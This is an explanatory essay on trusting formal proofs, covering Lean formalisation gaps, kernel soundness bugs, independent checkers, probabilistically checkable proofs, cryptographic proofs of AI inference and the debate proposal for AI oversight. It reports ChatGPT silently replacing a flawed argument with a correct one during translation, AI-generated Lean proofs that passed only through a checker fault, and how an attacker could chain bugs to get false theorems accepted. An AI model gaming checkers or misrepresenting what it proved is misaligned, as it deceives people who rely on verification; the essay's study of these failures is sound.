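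Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, begin with a toy example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead wrote a correct proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. An author who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would have thought the original argument was correct.

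They then turn to OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper limits how sharply the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary, given limits on its input. To control the first *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses *m* + 5, and its proof adds up a different series. So Lean has checked a weaker lemma than the one in print. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the printed lemma is false, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But someone who wants to cite the printed lemma has to check its proof in the usual way.

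They also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose correctly in every case. In a precise sense, the task is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve either. This result rules out a translator guaranteed to be right on all possible texts, but a mathematician can still read one line of Lean and see that it allows zero.

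A reader can rely on the theorem if the formal statement matches the written one, but relying on the written derivation also requires the formal argument to match it. The kernel can't check that second match because it processes only the formal proof.

### Verified software and what lies around it

For software, the formal statement is a specification, and the gap between it and the world is wider than for a theorem about whole numbers, because a program depends on its surroundings. These include the operating system, the compiler, the hardware and files from untrusted sources, and the proof covers only the parts that somebody described.

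Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a verified version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because the theorem on its own doesn't require the compressed version to be any smaller.

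*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by *fuzzing*, running a program on many mutated inputs and watching for crashes. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent, Claude, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with other tools that detect misuse of memory. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory fault in the verified code, which it described as among the most memory-safe it had analysed.

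It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. If a tiny file's header listed an absurdly large item, the program would try to reserve enough memory for it and crash. The other fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. An extreme request could make the program reserve far too little memory and then write past the end of it. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct.

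A test that looks for crashes in this way can't confirm the theorems, and didn't need to for the verified code, but it gives evidence about where faults remain once the proofs are done. The same pattern appeared 15 years earlier in a test of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, which found bugs in an unverified stage but none in the verified optimisation stages.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that run across several machines and had formal proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false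 assumptions about the network, the disk or another component.

### Bugs in the kernel

None of the failures so far involve a bug in the kernel. A kernel bug is worse in principle, because it can break the guarantee for every statement at once. People usually demonstrate such a bug by getting the kernel to accept a proof of *False*, a statement that is false by definition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts this proof can be made to accept any statement as a theorem.

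AI systems have made the search for such bugs much quicker. In March 2026, a search using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another long-established proof assistant.

A similar case arose in Lean in July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Every number tried so far has done so. Kumar's proof contained no unfinished parts, and it was accepted by both Lean and nanoda, the independent checker that the Fermat team later used.

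In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the kernel skipped a check on part of one complicated kind of data definition, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour. Ordinary users were unlikely to hit the bug by accident, because the layer of Lean that reads what people type would have caught the invalid expression. To trigger the bug, someone had to bypass that layer and send the definition directly to the kernel.

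The nanoda checker didn't have this bug but had another, an omitted check in an unrelated place, which its developer had fixed a week before the report of the Lean bug. Kumar's proof had passed a version of nanoda from before that fix, which checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped but wrongly accepted it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

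A closer search then found more soundness problems. The August release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five fixes for definite soundness problems, including the Collatz one. Two of these five problems could have affected people who used comparator with only Lean's kernel.

Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. In September, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a nonsensical proof of a few lines with Lean's blue check marks beside it. Someone looking at the editor could not have told it from a valid one. The cause was a fault in how the runtime cut up text, and Ilunga stresses that it wasn't a bug in the kernel's logic.

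This matters even when nobody intends an attack. An older fault let one of Lean's proof-search commands report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three published "proofs" by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on it. The Lean Language Reference now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs written to deceive. That seems the right default, since a system that keeps every proof that passes will also keep those that pass because of a bug.

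### Smaller kernels and proven kernels

One remedy is to give the kernel less to do. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that logicians used to assume as little as possible and derive the rest, while systems like Lean build complicated features into the trusted core. The Collatz bug was in such a feature. If the software derived such features from simpler rules, a mistake in the derivation would make a proof fail, as a mistake in a search command does. The argument is persuasive, but a small kernel can still have bugs, and Paulson grants that Isabelle, a system in Milner's tradition, has had soundness bugs too.

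Another remedy is to verify the kernel. In October Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, including con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means it can be interpreted as a collection of true statements about sets. The proposition False has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for routine use.

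Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument circular but not viciously so. A logical mistake could make con-leche unsound only if the official kernel had a bug and the proof relied on it. The theorem covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program, which is where lean-zip's hidden fault was. The developers therefore wrote a second version, con-ron, in Rust and proved that it follows the same algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would have to exist in both languages to cause the same error in both kernels.

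The most basic thing a Lean user has to trust is that Lean's logic is consistent. This is an old assumption, and probably the least worrying one. Hales cites work by Benjamin Werner from 1997, which shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore imply a contradiction in a theory close to the foundations that most mathematicians already accept. The con-leche proof rests on a similar assumption.

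### Why two checkers are not independent

Running several kernels seems to offer more protection than running one. If two kernels each accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will accept the same faulty proof one time in a million.

That calculation holds for faulty proofs that arrive at random, but not for someone determined to get a false theorem accepted. They can look for a bug in the first checker, then for one in the second, and then write a single proof that uses both. The calculation multiplied the chances of failure, whereas the effort of the two searches adds. If each search takes a week, the attack takes about two weeks plus the time to combine the bugs. According to the notes for the July fix, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the nature of the Lean bug made such combinations possible. Kumar's proof is an example. Other pairs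 of bugs might not combine so easily.

The checkers may also share mistakes. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had ported the faulty part from the kernel. Writing checkers separately is a better safeguard, but people tend to find the same parts of a task hard, so even independently developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs, as *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* notes.

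Paulson goes further and doubts that independent checkers have been useful enough to justify the effort. Five days after the false disproof appeared, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. Storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them is a constant burden for the sake of a backup, and in July the backup failed too.

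Later evidence is more favorable to independent checkers. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a page in a public collection of tests for kernels, records another bug in the official kernel, present in several versions up to August. The official kernel accepted a false result even when it replayed the stored proof from scratch. Kernels that work out the relevant rule themselves rejected it. This shows that a second implementation would have stopped a false proof that the official kernel accepted. It doesn't fully answer Paulson, because the test was designed around the bug, and the page doesn't show that an independent checker discovered it.

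De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, provided that users keep every checker up to date. An attacker then needs several bugs that are unfixed at the same time and can be exploited in a single proof. This makes an attack harder, perhaps much harder, but nobody can assign its success the small probability that the definition of soundness requires.

Checking a proof with more kernels also doesn't show that the theorem was stated correctly, as the false Goldbach conjecture showed. The defence is a fixed reference statement, such as comparator's trusted file, which a person writes before looking at any proof. Without one, the proof's author could redefine a symbol so that a familiar-looking line meant something else. Even with a reference statement, according to the Lean Language Reference, the user still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator's code, the sealed-off environment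 in which it builds the proof, and the person who wrote the reference statement. The user also has to trust that no bug fools every checker at once.

### When the statement is easier to judge than the proof

Further engineering can reduce how much trust most of the items on that list require, and everyone who uses Lean benefits. A fix to the kernel, for example, protects every theorem. But each new result has its own statement, and somebody has to judge it.

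The method is therefore worth using when the statement, with all the definitions it needs, is much easier to judge than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal. Its proof takes 13 million lines, but its statement takes one and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib defines and thousands of other theorems rely on. Reading the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups is a serious task for an expert, but far less work than reading the proof. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is harder to judge. According to Buzzard, a recent Lean version of the statement alone rests on more than 10,000 lines that aren't in Mathlib. A formal proof would still be valuable, but only after specialists had spent a long time checking those lines.

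The round-trip theorem for lean-zip is short and easy to understand, and a reader can rely on it without reading the code. A full specification of how the program should handle every damaged or malicious archive would be much longer. Once a specification is as long and complicated as the program it describes, judging it takes about as much work as reading the program and leaves as many chances to miss something.

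## Probabilistically checkable proofs: how a few random symbols can be enough

Lean's kernel has to check every step of a proof, however short the theorem's statement is. Checking twenty steps at random would be much quicker, but if a 10,000-step proof has one wrong step, this would find it only 0.2% of the time.

The remedy is to rewrite the proof so that any error shows up in many places, which computer scientists learned to do in the early 1990s. The rewritten proof is called a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP. According to Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition*, a checker who reads 300 bits (zeros and ones) of a PCP will accept a wrong proof with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the proof is, and will never reject a correct one.

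This sounds impossible, because a flawed proof may have only one bad line. Arora points out that copying the bad line throughout the text wouldn't help, since a dishonest author would not copy it.

### The PCP theorem

Two 1992 papers proved the theorem, one by Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra and the other by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy. In symbols, the theorem is NP = PCP(log n, 1).

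The left side, NP, is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a given network so that linked nodes always differ. A colouring is easy to check, even when it is very hard to find. Another example is whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most *n* symbols.

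The right side describes a verifier that tosses some coins, uses them to pick a few positions in the certificate, and reads only those. The "log n" means that the number of tosses grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, and the "1" means that the number of bits read doesn't grow at all. If the true answer is yes, some certificate always passes (completeness), and if it is no, every certificate fails at least half the time (soundness).

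A logarithmic number of coin tosses is enough because the verifier uses them only to pick which positions in the certificate to read. Twenty tosses can pick out any of about a million positions, and thirty any of about a billion. Limiting the tosses also keeps the certificate to a reasonable length, since the verifier could never read the extra positions in a longer one.

The theorem states that the two classes are the same. Any "yes" answer with a certificate that a computer can check by reading all of it also has one that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Radhakrishnan and Sudan, 2006) puts that number at about a million for an error of one half in the original construction. Johan Håstad later reduced it to three, with an error only slightly above one half. Running a three-bit test a hundred times gives Arora's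 figure of 300 bits.

### Two tables for three unknowns

The full construction is intricate. A simpler one also requires reading only a fixed number of bits, but its rewritten text is extremely long. *PCP based on Linearity Testing* (Hansen and Rasmussen, 2010) presents it with two tables, and *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2008) gives a one-table version with exact constants.

The construction uses only the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The prover claims to have a solution to a system of equations in which each term is a constant, an unknown or a product of two unknowns. Any question in NP can be turned into a system like this, which has a solution exactly when the answer is yes. An unknown can stand for each bit of a formal proof or a computation, and equations can express the rules that connect the bits. For example, *ab* = *c* requires that *c* is 1 exactly when *a* and *b* both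 are.

Radhakrishnan and Sudan describe an even stranger translation. Given a conjecture that might have a 10,000-page proof, a computer can quickly produce three huge whole numbers, *N*, *L* and *U*, such that such a proof exists exactly when *N* has a divisor between *L* and *U*.

Here is a tiny system of equations:

- *x* + *y* = 1
- *xz* = 1

Its only solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 0, *z* = 1. With three unknowns, the verifier could just read the solution. With a million unknowns that would mean reading a million bits, so the prover writes out two tables instead. The first gives the sum of every possible selection of the unknowns:

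| Selection | none | *x* | *y* | *z* | *x*+*y* | *x*+*z* | *y*+*z* | *x*+*y*+*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second table does the same for the nine products *xx*, *xy*, *xz*, *yx* and so on. It has 512 entries, one for each possible selection of products. For example, the entry for *xx* + *xz* + *yz* is 1 + 1 + 0 = 0.

An honest prover fills in the tables this way, but a dishonest one can write anything. The verifier therefore runs three tests.

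### Is it a table of sums?

The *linearity test* checks whether a table could have come from adding up fixed bits. Here *f*(*r*) is the table's entry at selection *r*. When two selections are added, an unknown that appears in both cancels out, because 1 + 1 = 0. If the table did come from adding up fixed bits, *f*(*r*) + *f*(*s*) = *f*(*r* + *s*) for every *r* and *s*. The verifier picks *r* and *s* at random, reads the three entries and checks the addition. For example, if *r* is *x* + *y* and *s* is *y* + *z*, their sum is *x* + *z*. The table's entries for these three selections are 1, 1 and 0, and 1 + 1 = 0, so the test passes.

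If the prover changes the entry for *x* + *z* from 0 to 1, that check fails, as do 17 others among the 64 possible choices of *r* and *s*. More generally, Katz proves that if a table differs from every true table of sums in at least a fraction ε of its entries, a single linearity test rejects it with probability at least ε. A table that nearly always passes must therefore be nearly identical to the table of sums for some particular bits.

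A nearly correct table can still have a few wrong entries, and a dishonest prover might put them exactly where the verifier needs to look. The verifier therefore uses *self-correction* to avoid reading those entries directly. To find *f*(*v*), it picks a random *r*, reads *f*(*r*) and *f*(*r* + *v*), and adds them. In a true table of sums, the result is *f*(*v*). Each of the two positions, taken alone, is completely random, so the prover can't target them. If one entry in 48 is wrong, this method gives a wrong value at most one time in 24.

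### Do the two tables agree?

Both tables may pass the linearity test and still be inconsistent with each other. The prover might have based the second table on nine bits that aren't the products of *x*, *y* and *z*.

To test this, the verifier again picks two random selections, looks up their sums in the first table and multiplies them. The result should match the second table's entry for the two selections multiplied out. For *x* + *y* and *y* + *z*, the first table gives 1 × 1 = 1. Multiplied out, (*x* + *y*)(*y* + *z*) is *xy* + *xz* + *yy* + *yz*, and the correct entry for that selection in the second table is 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

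If the bits behind the second table are not the right products, this comparison detects the mismatch at least a quarter of the time, because each of the two random selections has at least an even chance of preserving the discrepancy.

### Do the bits solve the equations?

The checks so far show that the tables represent some definite bits, but not that these bits solve the system. Checking every equation would take too many reads, and checking one at random would bring back the original problem, because it would almost always miss a single violated equation among 10,000.

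The verifier instead tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the ones that come up heads. The sum is another equation of the same kind, and its left side, apart from any constants, is a single entry in the second table. (A lone *x* counts as *xx*, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1.)

To see what happens when the prover is cheating, add a third equation to the system:

- *yz* = 1

The equations now have no solution. The second requires *x* and *z* to be 1, and the third requires *y* to be 1, which makes *x* + *y* equal 0, not 1. Suppose the prover gives the same tables as before, so that only the third equation fails. If the coins select the first two equations, their sum is *x* + *y* + *xz* = 0. The table gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the check passes. If they select the first and third, the sum is *x* + *y* + *yz* = 0, but the table gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so the check fails. Of the eight possible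 selections of equations, the four that include the third one fail the check.

Exactly half of the selections expose the fraud, however many equations there are and however many of them fail. Each selection that leaves out a particular violated equation can be paired with the same selection plus that equation. Adding a violated equation to a sum turns a match between the two sides into a mismatch, or a mismatch into a match, so exactly one selection in each pair exposes the fraud. If one equation in 10,000 is bad, checking a random equation finds it one time in 10,000, while checking the sum of a random selection exposes it half the time.

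### Eleven bits at a time

Katz's one-table version reads three bits for the linearity test, six for the consistency test and two for the equations. If the system has no solution, one pass through these eleven bits rejects any text with probability at least 1/48. A single pass is a weak test, but the chance that 33 passes with fresh random choices all accept is below one half.

Together, those 33 passes form one test that errs at most half the time. If the verifier repeats the test 20 times, the chance that the test errs every time is at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The verifier reads 7,260 bits in total, however many equations the system has.

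The calculation assumes that the prover had to fix the whole text before the verifier tossed any coins. A prover who knew which entries the verifier would read could make just those entries agree.

### Why the error has nowhere to hide

Even when a wrong solution differs from a right one in a single bit, their tables differ in many entries. If *z* changes from 1 to 0 in the example, every sum that includes *z* changes, which is half of the first table. Any two different sets of bits have tables of sums that differ in exactly half their entries. Engineers use codes with this kind of property to recover messages sent over noisy lines, since a few flipped symbols can't turn one encoded message into another.

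A dishonest prover therefore has two options. It can fill in the tables faithfully for bits that don't solve the system, but then half of all random sums of equations come out wrong. Or it can alter the tables so that those sums come out right, but then the tables must depart from the correct format in many places, and the linearity and consistency tests check for such departures. Unlike copying the bad line, this method spreads the error without the prover's help.

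The drawback is the proof's length. With *n* unknowns, the two tables have 2ⁿ and 2^(n²) entries. Three unknowns take 520 bits. Twenty take more than 2⁴⁰⁰, a 121-digit number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real proof of 10,000 steps would have many thousands of unknowns.

The 1992 proof of the full theorem avoids this by encoding the solution mainly as values of polynomials. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of low degree likewise agree in only a few places. For example, in a number system with 1,009 elements, two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most about 1% of inputs. Any difference still spreads over nearly the whole text, and the text is short enough to write down.

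Early versions of this argument stacked several encodings and were notoriously hard to teach. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) simplifies it enough that the instructions for the verifier and for an honest prover fit on about a page each. The team has also implemented both in Python, and a formal version of the proof exists in Lean, so anyone who doubts the theorem can have Lean's kernel check every step.

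The huge tables are still practical when the thing to be encoded is tiny. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024), which constructs PCPs not much longer than the original proof, uses a table construction for quadratic equations as one component.

### Dinur's way: doubling the damage

Irit Dinur found a quite different proof in 2005, which starts with the plain spot check and improves it round by round.

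Suppose each node in a network needs a colour, and each link sets a condition on the colours at its two ends. The verifier picks a link at random and reads those two colours. If no colouring satisfies all *m* links, every colouring fails at least one, so the verifier finds a failure with probability at least 1/*m*. With 10,000 links, the guaranteed chance is only one in 10,000, which is the same problem as before.

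*The PCP Theorem by gap amplification* (Dinur, 2005) shows how to transform the network so that the smallest possible share of failing links at least doubles, while the network grows by at most a constant factor. A network that had a valid colouring still has one. Repeating the transformation raises the share from 1/*m* to a fixed constant in about log₂ *m* rounds, which is 14 rounds for 10,000 links. After that, doubling no longer works, but repeating the test further increases the chance of finding a failing link.

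Each round has two parts. In the first, every node gets a longer label that lists the claimed colours of all the nodes within a few steps of it. A new link joins two nodes at the ends of a short walk, and it is satisfied if their labels agree wherever they overlap and break none of the old conditions they cover. Checking one new link therefore tests many old conditions at once. The network must be well connected (an *expander*), because otherwise the failing links might be clustered where few walks reach them.

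The labels are now too long to read efficiently. So in the second part the prover encodes each label, which brings the labels back to their original size but loses some of the gain. Radhakrishnan and Sudan explain that this is still worthwhile because the loss is a fixed factor however long the labels were, while the gain in the first part can be made as large as one likes. Dinur makes that gain large enough to leave a net factor of two.

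If the constant factor of growth per round were ten, 14 rounds would make the network 10¹⁴ times larger. Its size would still be a fixed power of the original size, but the network would be useless in practice. Dinur used the same doubling step to construct much shorter PCPs, which are longer than the original only by a factor that grows like a power of the logarithm of the original's length.

### What the encoding needs

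These constructions all depend on an exact rule for what counts as valid, because the equations or the conditions on the links express that rule. Arora notes that the original proof has to be in a formal system, "since computers do not understand English." The requirement still holds, even though computers now handle English rather well. One could take an AI model's approval of each paragraph as the rule, since running a model is a computation that equations can describe. The PCP would then certify that the model approved every paragraph, but the paragraphs could still be wrong.

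The prover also has to encode the proof, because a verifier can't learn much from reading 300 bits of an ordinary one. The encoding is mechanical, but it requires the complete proof, so a verifier who did it would have to read the whole proof first.

The verifier also needs the exact statement. In the test with random sums, it works out from the statement which equations to add and what the total should be, so a PCP reduces how much of the proof it reads but not how much of the statement. If the statement is a mistranslation, like the false version of Goldbach's conjecture that six kernels accepted, a PCP will certify the mistranslation just as reliably.

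Ordinary prose meets none of these conditions. If one of a report's 10,000 sentences is false, a reader who samples 20 of them again has only a 0.2% chance of finding it. Requiring redundancy, for example by having the author state every important claim in five different places, would help catch slips, since a careless author might contradict themselves, but an author who is consistently wrong would pass. The tables for the equations can be checked this way because their format forces them to represent one definite solution and the equations then test that solution. Searching a report for contradictions is a rough substitute for the format, but prose has no equivalent of the equations to test whether a consistent account is correct.

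### Proofs that a program ran correctly

In practice, PCPs are used mainly to certify computations. A program's run suits the method because each machine state follows from the previous one by a fixed rule. The claim about the whole run, that program *P* produces output *y* when given input *x*, is exact even if *y* is an essay.

Sending the verifier the whole encoded text would waste most of the saving, so in practical systems the prover first sends a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the text. When the verifier requests an entry, the prover supplies it with a little extra data showing that it matches the fingerprint. The commitment fixes the text before the verifier chooses where to look, but it also weakens the guarantee slightly. On its own, a PCP is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. With a commitment, a prover who could break the cryptography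 could change entries after seeing which ones the verifier requested.

The result is a *succinct proof*, which is short and quick to check. If it also hides the prover's private data, it is a *zero-knowledge proof*. Many current systems are based as much on interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover in several rounds, as on PCPs.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that do this for AI models. A customer who pays for a large model can't tell whether the provider is running a smaller one. With a proof of inference, the provider commits to the model's weights once, then attaches to each answer a proof that the model with those weights produced it from the customer's input.

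Checking such a proof takes far less time than producing it. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the system zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof, which took 2.36 seconds to check. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

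Those figures are for single passes or steps, whereas a useful answer needs a pass for every token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole generated text at once. It reaches 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for a small version of Gemma 3. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

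The company Attestable reports far more, 53 tokens a *second* for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one graphics processor. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, as of 12 August the company had not named the proof system behind this figure, so nobody outside could review its soundness. That is a serious gap, because the method is meant to remove the need to trust the provider.

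Much of the prover's extra work comes from arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they use low-precision numbers, but the proofs need exact arithmetic on much longer ones. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the job fits on one processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured start by converting the model to whole or fixed-point numbers, so the proof is about the converted model. A careful customer would want to know how closely that model matches the advertised one.

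*NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer, so that many machines can work in parallel. As with the cards in the Fermat project, the connections between the pieces matter as much as the pieces, because every layer's proof could be valid even if one layer's input wasn't the previous layer's output. The system therefore also commits to the values passed between layers.

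*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a scheme that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The prover commits to a record of the whole run, then reveals only the values along one path of neurons. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.44. This is closer to a spot check than to a PCP, because the scheme doesn't spread an error over the record. It assumes that runs of different models are easy enough to tell apart, which may well be good enough to catch a provider who swaps in a cheaper model.

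### A correct run and a true answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The provider can attach a valid proof that this model produced this output from this question, even though the answer is wrong. The equations in the proof only check whether the computation was carried out correctly.

The same goes for more consequential outputs. A software company could prove that a particular model had reviewed its code and reported no faults. This would be useful to a customer who suspected that no review had taken place, but the code could still have faults. Certificates about training have a similar limit. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove in 41 to 59 seconds that a trained model of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor picked, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The proof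 doesn't show how the model behaves on other inputs.

Unlike a language model, which can output anything, a sound proof checker accepts only what follows from the axioms. If the program is Lean's kernel and it outputs "accepted", a proof that it ran correctly is therefore also good evidence for the theorem, with the same reservations about the statement and the kernel as before. The cryptography would be the same as for the answer about Australia. In principle, a reader could confirm in seconds that the kernel had accepted the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, without the 96-core machine that Buzzard used, although somebody would first have to pay for a very expensive proof of that run.

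## Settling one disputed step: interactive proofs and debate

In a PCP, the prover fixes a long encoded text before the verifier reads any of it. An *interactive proof* doesn't need this text because the verifier can question the prover, choosing each question at random after hearing the previous answer. The prover may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power. The verifier has only a modest computer and random numbers that the prover can't predict.

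*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two networks. The prover claims that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. Nobody knows of a short certificate that proves this in general. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it started from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ. If one is just a relabelling of the other, the shuffled copy gives no clue, so the prover has to guess, and its chance of guessing right 24 times in a row is about 1 in 17 million.

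### Eight terms and three questions

The *sum-check protocol* can settle much harder questions. For example, suppose the prover claims that the values of the polynomial g(x, y, z) = xy + 2yz + 3x add up to 18 over the eight ways to set x, y and z to 0 or 1. Anyone can add eight numbers, but with 400 variables there would be 2⁴⁰⁰ of them.

Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover first leaves x as a variable and adds up the terms for every choice of y and z, which gives the line 14x + 2. The verifier checks that the line's values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 16, add up to 18. The verifier then picks a random value for x from 0 to 100, say 5. The line equals 72 at x = 5, so the prover now has to defend a smaller claim, that the four terms with x = 5 add up to 72. Two more rounds deal with y and z.

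| Claim | Prover's line | Verifier's check | Random pick | Line's value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight terms add up to 18 | 14x + 2 | 2 + 16 = 18 | x = 5 | 72 |
| Four terms add up to 72 | 12y + 30 | 30 + 42 = 72 | y = 4 | 78 |
| Two terms add up to 78 | 8z + 35 | 35 + 43 = 78 | z = 6 | 83 |

Finally, the verifier works out g(5, 4, 6) = 20 + 48 + 15 = 83 without help, and it matches.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 20. The true line would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 16x + 2. Two different lines cross at most once, and these two meet only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover must then defend another false claim, that the four terms add up to 82. Each round turns one false claim into another unless the verifier picks the crossing point. The last claim is about a single value of g, so the verifier can compute that value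 and reject the claim if it is false. The verifier therefore accepts the false sum with probability at most 3/101.

As with a PCP, the prover must commit before it learns the random choice. A prover that knew 5 was coming could send 25x + 48, which passes the first check (48 + 73 = 121, which leaves 20) and matches the true value at 5 (173, which leaves 72). It could answer truthfully from then on and win.

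Picking from a larger set of numbers makes the risk very small. Shu and colleagues use 2⁶¹ − 1 numbers instead of 101, so a false sum over 400 variables passes with probability below 2⁻⁵⁰, even if the prover sends curves of degree five instead of lines.

In 1989 Adi Shamir used these methods to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have an interactive proof with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory of at most a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. One such question is whether Black can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

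Shamir's proof turns the question into a polynomial, in which multiplication again represents "and". The variables have a meaning only at 0 ("no") and 1 ("yes"), but the polynomial can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 5 or 83, and the verifier's random questions are about its values there. Human judgement can't be extended in this way, because nobody can say what a reviewer would think of a report in which one sentence had a truth value of 5.

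### A critic in place of random numbers

*Debate* replaces the polynomial with a second AI system. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which one wins. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

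Suppose a prover claims that a computation of 1,024 steps turns one state of a machine into another. The prover must also give the state after step 512. The critic picks the half it disputes, the prover gives the state at that half's midpoint, and they repeat the process. The disputed stretch shrinks to 512 steps, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single step, which the judge checks. A million steps would take only 20 rounds. The two bookkeepers with different totals settled their dispute in much the same way, but here only the prover supplies intermediate results.

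Irving and colleagues show that debate with perfect debaters and a fast, reliable judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs can settle. The result requires that the parts together imply the claim, that the judge can settle the last step, and that the critic can find a flawed part whenever there is one.

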